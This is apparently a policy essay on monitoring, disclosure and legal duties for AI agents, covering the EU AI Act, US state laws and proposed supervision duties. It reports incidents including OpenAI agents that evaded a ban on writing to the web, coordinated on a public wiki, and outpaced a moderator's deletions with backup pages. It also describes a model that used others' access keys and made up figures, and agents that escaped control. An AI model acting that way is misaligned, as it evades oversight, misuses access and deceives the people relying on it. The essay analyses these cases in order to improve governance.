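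These duties would not apply to the agents in most of the earlier examples, because Fowler's groceries, Robb's keyboard and the customer's $2,000 transfer involve none of the listed uses. The Act also doesn't count someone using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose as a deployer, so a customer at home has no duty to monitor her agent. A general-purpose agent can still become high-risk if somebody uses it to screen applicants. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that offer such agents either to prohibit high-risk uses by contract and block them in the software, or to design for the strictest rules they can foresee.

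### When review comes too late

Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards may not be enough when the actions are irreversible, such as emailing outsiders, making payments, changing live databases or releasing code to live systems. They say a high-risk system that takes such actions may need prompts before important actions, ways to undo actions where feasible, and limits on autonomy that the deployer can adjust.

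In practice, this is right about a first harmful action, such as the disclosure of Robb's address. But reviewing actions afterwards is still the only way to notice harms that no single action reveals, such as a tendency to give parents lower scores.

Article 14 requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". The paper interprets this to mean that intervention before an irreversible action is necessary only if the provider's risk assessment finds that irreversible outcomes would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. That focus on outcomes is sensible. A recruitment agent can't unsend a mistaken rejection email, but an employer that notices the mistake the next morning can apologise and invite the applicant to an interview. If somebody else has already started the job, the harm may be permanent. The same email could therefore need approval if the job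 will be filled quickly, but only a daily review if hiring is slow.

The legal argument applies to fewer agents than the examples suggest. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and under the paper's classification, most agents that send emails, pay invoices or release code are not high-risk. The provider also assesses whether review afterwards is enough, and it may prefer that option because it interrupts customers less. So the Act will give good grounds for demanding approval before some irreversible actions by clinical or recruitment agents, but it won't create a general rule for agents that spend money.

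The proposed remedy also has a weakness, because people often approve dangerous actions when asked to, as Anthropic's test showed. Nannini and colleagues recognise part of this problem, citing the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" for the system's failures. They also worry that constant holds would encourage companies to reduce oversight, and suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the held action. An agent planning a trip could keep comparing museums while it waits for approval of a flight, but it shouldn't book a hotel for dates that may change. Once the traveller answers, the software should recheck the remaining steps before continuing.

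That would make approval less annoying without making people more attentive. The paper also recommends withholding permissions that a task doesn't need, much as read-only access does at a bank. For example, an agent that summarises emails shouldn't be able to send them.

The table sets these rules side by side.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What they record | What they review | How soon | Who can stop it |
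|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (in force) | Health care organisations, insurers and their business associates | Activity in systems with electronic patient records | Audit logs, access reports and incident records | "Regularly", at intervals the organisation sets | The organisation, by closing an account or cutting off access |
| US and EU medical device rules (in force) | Mainly the manufacturer | Complaints, malfunctions, injuries and deaths | Performance across all devices sold | Usually 30 days to report serious harm in the US and 15 in the EU, with shorter deadlines for urgent cases | The clinician, for one device; the manufacturer or regulator, through a recall |
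| California driverless vehicle rules (in force) | The manufacturer, including a company that adds self-driving technology | Vehicle status, failures, and sensor data from before a collision | The vehicle's condition and its communication link | Continuously; 30 seconds to answer emergency officials | Remote staff, for one vehicle; the DMV, for a fleet |
| Lawyers' supervision duties (in force through state rules) | Managing and supervising lawyers | No specific log | The work of assistants and AI tools | Before relying on it | The lawyer, by not sending or filing it |
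| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers and deployers | Automatic event logs, normally kept for at least six months | The system in use, by deployers; its performance over time, by providers | During use and throughout its lifetime | The deployer's overseers, by overriding or halting it; authorities, by restricting or withdrawing it |

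## Can disclosure take the place of ongoing monitoring?

The EU's duties on high-risk systems will not cover most of the agents that shop, send mail or move money for ordinary people. American rules for the largest AI developers rely mainly on disclosure, which is cheaper than monitoring and usually less intrusive, but probably less effective.

Disclosure covers three practices. Developers publish documents before anyone uses an agent, they or their agents tell a user or a service that an agent is acting, and they report what went wrong after an incident. Each practice helps only if somebody reads the information and can act on it in time.

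### What developers publish in advance

Documents published before a shopping agent is used can help a customer decide which permissions to give it, a start-up decide whether to build on a different model, and a bank decide whether to block the agent. But nobody can learn from these documents that the agent is about to order a particular shirt.

Such a document often takes the form of a system card, a report on what a model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Joshi (2025), in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, complained that the cards from OpenAI and Anthropic included vague assurances about reducing risks, without supporting evidence. Other developers had published late or not at all. Even an exact figure can be hard to use. Anthropic had reported that an experimental agent blocked 88% of attempts to hijack it with hostile text. About one attempt in eight therefore succeeded,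 but the figure doesn't show which attacks got through or whether that rate was acceptable for an agent with access to a bank account.

Many developers publish less than that. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what was publicly known about 30 leading agents at the end of 2025, using documents and correspondence with developers. Only four had their own system card rather than one for the underlying model. For 25, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. A card for the model alone leaves out much of what a customer needs to know, because the permissions and approval prompts are part of the software around the model.

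In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined whether a reader of public documents could follow an agent's action from the permission behind it to the repair of any damage. They reviewed 63 documents released since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One researcher judged how clearly each document described each function. The standard was fairly demanding, since a general promise of human oversight counted as only a partial description unless the document made clear when a person stepped in and for which actions.

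| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear | Visibly absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Limits of its authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Checkpoints before important actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent checks on its work | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery after a mistake | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
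| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(In three rows the figures add up to 62, because the function did not apply to one of the documents.)

The researchers chose documents with a lot of detail about how agents work, so the counts don't show how common these controls are in real products. No second person independently checked the coding. There is also little reason for a research paper to explain refunds, but the 17 other documents show the same pattern. Of those, 11 clearly described the tools and nine the traces, while none clearly described recovery. One described a way to challenge an action, but it concerned the design of AI systems in general, not a working agent.

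The shirt customer could therefore probably learn from public documents that an agent can use a shop's checkout. She would be much less likely to learn when it has to stop and ask, or how to get an order undone. The buyer who turned up late at night for Robb's keyboard would have been worse off, because he had not chosen the agent and had no reason to look for its documents. Shi and DiFranzo found that 30 of the documents clearly recognised effects on third parties but rarely included a procedure those people could use.

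### Telling people that an agent is acting

A notice is more timely, because it concerns an action happening now. If Muse had labelled its message to the keyboard buyer as written by an agent, he might have checked that Robb was home before setting out. A shop that knows an agent is placing an order can ask the customer to confirm it.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers to design their AI systems so that anyone dealing directly with one knows it is AI, unless that is obvious. This would help a buyer who exchanges messages with a seller's agent. It does little for a shop whose checkout software deals with an agent, because no person at the shop is interacting with it.

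Joshi noted in April 2025 that there was no standard way to distinguish agents' internet traffic from people's. Signed web requests have since let websites identify the agents that use them. Some developers instead disguise their agents. The index found at least six whose browser details and network addresses imitated those of human visitors. A shop that wanted to ask for confirmation when an agent visited would not recognize these agents.

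A notice to the account holder can arrive too late, as the card alert about Fowler's eggs did. It prevents harm only if the recipient can still cancel the action, or if the action waits for an answer, which makes the notice a hold. If the recipient is software, it can at least check every notice as reliably as the first. For example, a shop could automatically refuse any agent's order over $100 that arrived without the customer's confirmation.

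### Does anybody read it?

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the general case against mandated disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that it works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it accurately, and ordinary people notice it, read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. It usually fails at the steps that depend on readers. When Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to 90 online software companies, only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

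Shortening a disclosure helps less than one might expect, because it still competes for attention with all the others a person receives. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think lawmakers like disclosure because it costs the government little and meets little opposition, so it can take the place of rules that would do more good. The banks' new terms on AI agents disclose that a customer may have to bear the losses her agent causes, but many customers probably won't read them and will find this out only after losing money.

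Fung, Graham and Weil are more hopeful about narrower policies. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they argue that disclosure can work when people receive the information while they are making a decision, in a form they can use immediately. Companies must also notice that people are choosing differently and have a reason to improve. A favourite example is Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began grading restaurants' hygiene and having them display the grade at the entrance. A diner can understand a "C" immediately and eat elsewhere, which gives the restaurant a reason to clean its kitchen.

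The evidence that the grades made people healthier is weaker than it once looked. Jin and Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found in 2019 that this result did not hold with better data and methods. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, and illness fell afterwards even in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The theory may still be right about which disclosures people use, but getting people to look at a grade does not necessarily prevent harm.

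For an agent, the equivalent of the grade would be a line beside the checkout permission stating how often the agent bought without asking in a standard test. The shirt customer would find that far more useful than a long system card. Someone would first have to design the test and run it on every agent, then rerun it whenever a model changed.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is about ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions. It applies much less to reports sent to a company's security staff or a regulator, who have professional reasons to read them and some power to respond. Incident reports are often meant for these readers, so the question is whether the reports reach them.

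### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

DSEwiki is a 25-year-old German-language website for software developers that anyone can edit. It received about 20 edits in the decade before AI agents from OpenAI arrived. Between May and July 2026, the agents made roughly 17,000 edits there and about 1,000 posts on other sites. The public learned of this on 4 September, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's public edit history.

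OpenAI had given the agents timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. One agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, a break of more than 43 minutes, and then 65 seconds for the next question. An agent that knew the next question in advance could use the break to find the answer, and many agents received questions that others had already answered. OpenAI apparently meant the agents to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way to write and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

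*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents made test edits on one wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on another, DSEwiki, on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up. Activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week.

By 19 June the agents had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they began making backup copies with names starting "ZZZ". The moderator was removing about 100 pages a day while the agents were creating about 400, according to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026). The agents' editing stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. The moderator finished the repairs about five weeks after the June halt.

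The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. Network addresses were better evidence of who ran them. About 98.5% of the DSEwiki edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. On 21 June, visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI in San Francisco began looking at the pages, browsing the way people do, and the editing stopped the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

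The outside investigators could not see the agents' chains of thought, so they had to infer the reasons for the agents' behavior from the posts alone. They also could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing, and they could not recover some deleted pages. OpenAI may have all of this information. An outside reconstruction can establish a surprising amount about what happened on a public website, but it would have been nearly impossible if the agents had used a private mailbox or a bank account.

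The moderator noticed the agents 19 days before the first sign that anyone at OpenAI had noticed them. If the researchers' inference is right, OpenAI knew about the wiki by 21 June, six days before its on-call staff looked at the suspicious scanning in the ExploitGym run and let the run continue. If OpenAI had circulated a warning internally that week, the staff might have taken the scanning more seriously.

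### "Past time" for a standard

OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki for 74 days after the editing first stopped. In August, it published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published the outside investigators' findings. According to collusion.wiki, neither explicitly mentions the wiki. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that they therefore left out an important part of the story. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with some safeguards off, but the agents on the wiki were assigned ordinary web searches. People trying to judge how far the test had caused the break-in would have wanted to know about the wiki agents.

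Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. On 5 September, it acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and explained its silence.

OpenAI's disclosure depended on how it classified each episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, mainly as a research question to write up in papers and system cards. The Hugging Face break-in was a security incident, so OpenAI followed its usual security process and disclosed it quickly. The wiki episode seemed to OpenAI like another example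 of a kind of misalignment it had already described. The company conceded that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes it as saying that it was "past time for us to define standards".

The classification made some sense for researchers, who care whether behaviour is new, but not for the moderator, who needed to know whose agents these were and whom to ask to stop them. Whether a developer notifies someone should depend on whether its agent affected that person, even if the developer has seen the behaviour before. OpenAI said in September that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways.

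OpenAI told at least one regulator about the wiki. According to Nolan, the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report, but would not say when it arrived. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's code of practice sets deadlines from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. If the report came in June, European officials knew about the wiki months before the public, and perhaps before the moderator knew who was responsible.

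### OpenAI's framework of 16 September

Eleven days after its admission, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on its models' behaviour. In one case from October 2025, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. In another, a model looking up earnings figures searched for other people's access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI acknowledging that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

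Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff then decide whether to publish it and place it on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- OpenAI aims to publish an incident that needs little further work within six business days.
- It allows 12 business days for an incident that needs a minor investigation.
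- It sets no fixed deadline for a complex case, such as one that may require notifying another company.

OpenAI's disclosure framework is an improvement on having no process. Employees can now formally propose disclosing something they think the public should know, and OpenAI intends to publish before it fully understands the behaviour. But the framework is slowest in the cases outsiders most need to hear about quickly. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the track with no deadline, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. A full public account of such a case may well take months, but a private message to the victim should take hours, so the two need separate deadlines.

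OpenAI also decides for itself what to publish. It described the six reports as an initial set that did not cover every known case or show how often such behaviour occurs. The Business Times points out that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after others reported them. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late. Mowshowitz concludes that disclosure of such events has to be mandatory.

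### Eighty losses of control

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that voluntary disclosure can leave incidents out. According to the state, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

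IBTimes UK stresses that the figure counts cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that posted a file where it shouldn't have and a swarm that broke into another company might each count as one case. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has found, and pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework. In the statements quoted by NPR and the Associated Press, OpenAI does not dispute the number.

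The figure of 80 also counts only what OpenAI noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* emphasises that, by OpenAI's own account, it did not learn that it had lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. A law requiring OpenAI to report that break-in within an hour of discovery would have changed nothing while the break-in was under way, because OpenAI had not discovered it.

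If *d* is the share of incidents that a company detects and *r* the share of detected incidents that it discloses, then, leaving aside those that outsiders find,

share of incidents that the public hears about = d × r

Suppose a company detects half of all incidents and discloses a third of those it detects. The public would then learn of about 17% of all incidents. A perfectly enforced disclosure law would raise this to 50%, and only better monitoring could raise it further. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of its agents' incidents it detects, and OpenAI can't be sure either. Detection may also be getting harder. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own tests of its newer model, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much its chain of thought reveals about possible misbehaviour.

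Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. As with California's old disengagement reports, a developer that monitors its agents closely and reports 80 incidents looks worse than one that barely monitors and reports five. A rule requiring developers to publish incident counts would be fairer and more informative if they also had to publish how much of their agents' activity they monitor and how many planted test cases their monitors miss.

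### What the state laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarizing those assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

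SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly describes how the company detects, investigates and externally reports such incidents.

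The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An unwanted shirt, a stolen $2,000 and 18,000 wiki posts fall well below that threshold. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those at OpenAI.

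Even a reportable incident may stay out of public view, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The state's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. Keeping the reports confidential protects security details and may make companies more candid, but an anonymised annual summary is of little use to a shop or bank that wants to know this week whether a particular agent has started exceeding its limits.

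New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to have requirements similar to California's. It sets a shorter deadline, giving large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning enough to believe that one has occurred. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. As in California, the deadline depends on when the developer learns of an incident, and neither law directly requires developers to monitor what customers' agents do in their accounts.

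### What an auditor could find

Independent audits, which Illinois's SB 315 adds to state AI law, could address some of these weaknesses. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its published framework, while a reader has to take the developer's word for it. At OpenAI in early July, an auditor who asked for a list of test runs and a list of those covered by chain-of-thought monitoring would have found the ExploitGym tests missing from the second list. An auditor could also compare the incidents staff had flagged with those the company had published, and ask about the difference.

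An auditor could estimate the *d* in the formula by planting a hundred simulated violations among an agent's normal actions and counting how many the company's monitors catch. A bank or regulator would learn more from that figure than from the number of incidents the company reported.

These benefits depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can see. The three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had unusual access, but OpenAI set the terms, and the week or so they examined did not include the wiki. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. He wanted dozens of independent people with as much time and access as they needed. Giving auditors a legal right to the records can help, because a company then can't punish a critical report by refusing them access the next time.

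Audits are too slow to stop an agent. Even an auditor who visited every month would have missed most of the wiki episode as it happened. An auditor's job is to check that someone else is monitoring the agent and that the company's account of that monitoring is true.

The table compares the three kinds of disclosure with audits and monitoring.

| | How soon it can help | Main cost | Privacy | Value to outsiders who cannot monitor |
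|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents before use | Before any action, but only in general terms | Testing and writing for each new version | Little risk, because they need no customer's data | They can choose, restrict or block the agent |
| Notice that an agent is acting | Before the action, if the action waits for a response | Small for software, larger if people must read it | Reveals that someone uses an agent, and perhaps why | High for a service that can refuse or ask |
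| Incident report | Hours to months after discovery | Investigating and notifying | Can expose customers or victims unless edited | They can repair damage and protect themselves |
| Independent audit | Usually months later | Skilled people with access to records | The auditor may see private records | They can rely on claims that someone has checked |
| Active monitoring | Seconds to hours | Computing power and staff, all the time | Software or staff examine much of what the agent does | They benefit when it stops harm, but learn nothing from it directly |

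Monitoring is the most intrusive of these, and for many low-risk tasks a household might reasonably prefer an agent whose maker publishes good test results and never reads the household's mail. For irreversible actions, the table shows few substitutes for monitoring, because publishing documents or incident reports can neither hold a payment nor retract an address the agent has already shared.

Monitoring doesn't replace disclosure either. If OpenAI stopped the wiki agents on 22 June, as the researchers believe, its supervision eventually worked. But the moderator had no way to know the agents were gone, and nine days later some came back. OpenAI could easily have sent a short message explaining whose agents they were and whom to contact if they returned.

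A developer can't monitor an open model running on someone's laptop, so the documents it publishes with the model are nearly all it can offer the people who will deal with the agent.

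## Should developers have a duty to supervise?

A developer can do much more than publish documents about agents that run on its own computers, and people disagree about whether the law should require it to. A duty to supervise would oblige a company to watch for harmful actions by its agents, closely enough to hold or stop some of them, and to answer for the harm if it took too little care. The argument for placing this duty on developers has four premises:

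1. Agents exceed their scope often enough to matter.
2. They can do harm before anyone reads a log.
3. Developers can detect and stop some of these actions more cheaply than anyone else can.
4. Whoever can cheaply prevent harm to outsiders should do so.

The conclusion covers only actions that developers can stop with little effort or expense, and only harm to people who did not choose the agent.

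### Does the argument hold?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often agents that shop or send mail exceed their scope. The incidents involving Fowler's eggs and Robb's address are anecdotes, Anthropic's 52 real cases came from coding, and the 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to occurred in testing. But rare failures can add up. If a popular agent carried out ten million tasks a day and did serious harm outside its scope in one of every 100,000, it would harm about 100 people a day.

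An agent that sent emails to the wrong address half as often as a human clerk would be an improvement even with no supervision. That is a good reason to let agents work, but a weaker reason not to check them, since employers also check their clerks. Copies of an agent also share faults, so a mistake that one clerk makes once could appear in thousands of mailboxes on the same afternoon.

It is much clearer that harm can happen before anyone reads a log, as it did when Muse sent Robb's address to the keyboard buyer. This is a good reason to check irreversible actions before they happen, but a weaker reason to have staff read transcripts the next morning, which helps mainly with harms that build up over time.

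Whether developers can prevent harm more cheaply than others depends on who runs the agent. A developer that runs it can build a monitor once and use it for every customer, while a five-person start-up would struggle to build and test one. But when the start-up runs the agent, the start-up is the one that can hold the agent's calls, so the cheapest arrangement is probably for the developer to supply a monitor and the start-up to use it.

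OpenAI was well placed to supervise before the Hugging Face attack but did it badly. Opponents of a duty can cite this as evidence that requiring supervision would achieve little. But OpenAI adopted its rule about pausing after severe alerts only after the break-in, which suggests that an obligation to act might have helped. Developers also may not stay well placed to supervise. According to the Associated Press, California cites a November research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

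The claim that whoever can cheaply prevent harm should do so has a long history in law and economics. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Being able to prevent harm easily isn't enough to create a legal duty, since most American states don't require a passer-by to save a drowning stranger, however easy the rescue. The case for a duty is stronger for a developer than for a passer-by, because the developer built the agent and earns money from it.

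Outsiders could also do more to protect themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have argued for "AI resilience", their term for the organisations and systems that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they compare this to making driving safer by improving roads and enforcing seat belt and traffic laws. The comparison is reasonable, but American law also requires car manufacturers to install the seat belts. California's attorney general disagrees with OpenAI, arguing that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

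The argument is weaker when the person harmed is the customer, who chose the agent and can switch to another. It is strongest for someone like the keyboard buyer, who had no contract with Meta about Muse and no way to change its settings.

### Responsibility that falls between companies

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI discuss the problem of dividing responsibility among an agent's developer, deployer and user. They argue that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. Their suggested practices include requiring approval for important actions, monitoring agents automatically, and making sure that someone can always shut an agent down.

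It can easily become unclear which of these parties is responsible. If the start-up's shopping assistant buys the shirt, the developer can say that the start-up should have asked for confirmation before checkout. The start-up can say that the model ignored a clear instruction, and both can say that the customer granted access to checkout. All three statements may be true, and each party may have relied on another to prevent the purchase. It is also hard to identify who made the mistake when agents act "without their behavior having been specified in advance", a phrase from the paper that Goodman (2026) quotes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*.

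Shavit and colleagues offered their practices as a starting point and identified questions to settle before the practices could become rules. Contracts can settle some of these questions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) advises companies to make their agent suppliers agree to terms on security, logging, incident notices and liability. But a household or small business usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, and the keyboard buyer isn't a party to any of these contracts.

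### Agency law and negligence

When one person (the agent) acts for another person or firm (the principal), agency law usually determines who is responsible. A contract the agent makes binds the principal if the agent had actual authority, based on what the principal told the agent, or apparent authority, based on what the principal led the other side to believe. An employer must also generally pay for harm its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, sometimes even when it had forbidden what they did.

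Agency law fits software poorly. Agency is a relationship between persons who both consent to it, and the human agent owes duties of loyalty and care and can be sued for breaking them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. If a court applied this rule to the shirt purchase, it might treat it as the customer's own act, even though she had forbidden it. A court that treated the AI agent more like an employee would have to decide whose employee it was, since the customer gave it the task but the developer shaped how it behaves.

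Goodman, a law professor, discusses the scholar Noam Kolt's work on applying the duty of loyalty to AI agents. Kolt finds that this is not straightforward and would require new mechanisms in the agents' design and in the law. An AI agent has no money to pay damages, so the duty has to fall on a person or company.

Negligence law is more flexible, because it does not require anyone to decide what kind of thing the agent is. The injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused damage as a result. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test of reasonable care as a formula. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

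B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. A developer that could prevent a likely and serious harm with a cheap check would therefore have difficulty defending a decision not to use one.

Showing that its competitors don't monitor either might not help the developer. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have received weather warnings. Tugs did not generally carry radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

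Courts could develop a duty to supervise without a new statute, though the process would be slow and leave gaps. An injured person usually can't recover a purely financial loss from a careless stranger, which would exclude many of the losses that agents cause. She may also need the developer's logs to prove her case. A court could also hold the deployer responsible instead of the developer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares. The customer didn't have to involve the company that built the chatbot.

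### What California claims

California's November suit against OpenAI relies on two statutes. Section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while failing to follow its internal policies. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public bodies act to end a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

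These theories would lead to different duties. The claim about misleading promises requires a company to supervise as well as it said it would, so a developer could reduce its risk by promising less. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, but OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company's servers isn't an injury to the public. California responds that the same practices endanger any computer connected to the internet.

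One of OpenAI's statements may help the state. NPR reports that after the attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A developer that knows of a precaution and believes it matters will find it harder to argue that the precaution was unreasonable to expect. OpenAI can reply that safety researchers recommend many things and a company must choose among them.

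California has asked the court for an injunction, civil penalties and other remedies. The Associated Press reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it challenges. A court order to improve monitoring would impose a duty to supervise on OpenAI alone. The order would concern testing and training, however, and wouldn't directly require anyone to check a customer's agent before it sent an email. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's suit includes claims for negligence and strict liability, but that suit concerns harm from ChatGPT's conversations.

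Congress could deal with testing separately. The Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing environments for the most advanced models before release, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Warner's other proposal, the AI AGENT Act, is more relevant to customers' agents.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Warner introduced the Act as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. His office had argued in June that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave "in fiduciary-like manner" (Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026)). A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, must put another person's interests first.

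The June draft turns this into specific duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes largely the same ones in the bill as introduced. Under the duty of loyalty, an agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. Under the duty of care, it must act as carefully and skilfully as an ordinarily prudent person would in a similar position. It must also keep real-time records that she can ask to see, and it may not pass its authority to another company's agent without her express permission.

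Under the draft, a company could not use its terms of service to escape these duties. The draft judges a user's reasonable expectations without regard to inconsistent terms and doesn't allow "any form of user consent" to limit the duties. Meta could still cite Robb's "always allow" setting as evidence of what he expected, but the setting would not automatically decide the matter.

A company that operates or offers agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, before its agents used the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let it register by attesting to its own compliance, and the FTC or an approved certification body would have to evaluate the registration within 180 days. A certified company would be presumed to be complying unless the FTC showed otherwise. The FTC could remove a company from the register for violations,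 and each affected user would count as a separate violation in calculating any fine.

In return, registered agents would gain access to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, on the same terms as the users they act for. The draft's definition of an online provider includes personal finance services, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* lists online banking among the activities an agent could carry out. The largest banks might therefore have to admit agents they now block. They could set security standards and refuse agents that didn't meet them, but would have to report each refusal to the FTC.

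No provision of the June draft expressly requires anyone to read the records. The user may ask for them, but she would then be supervising the agent herself, after it had acted. Certification bodies would assess agents periodically and the FTC would assess compliance regularly, but either could do this by examining a company's policies and tests, without reading any purchase records.

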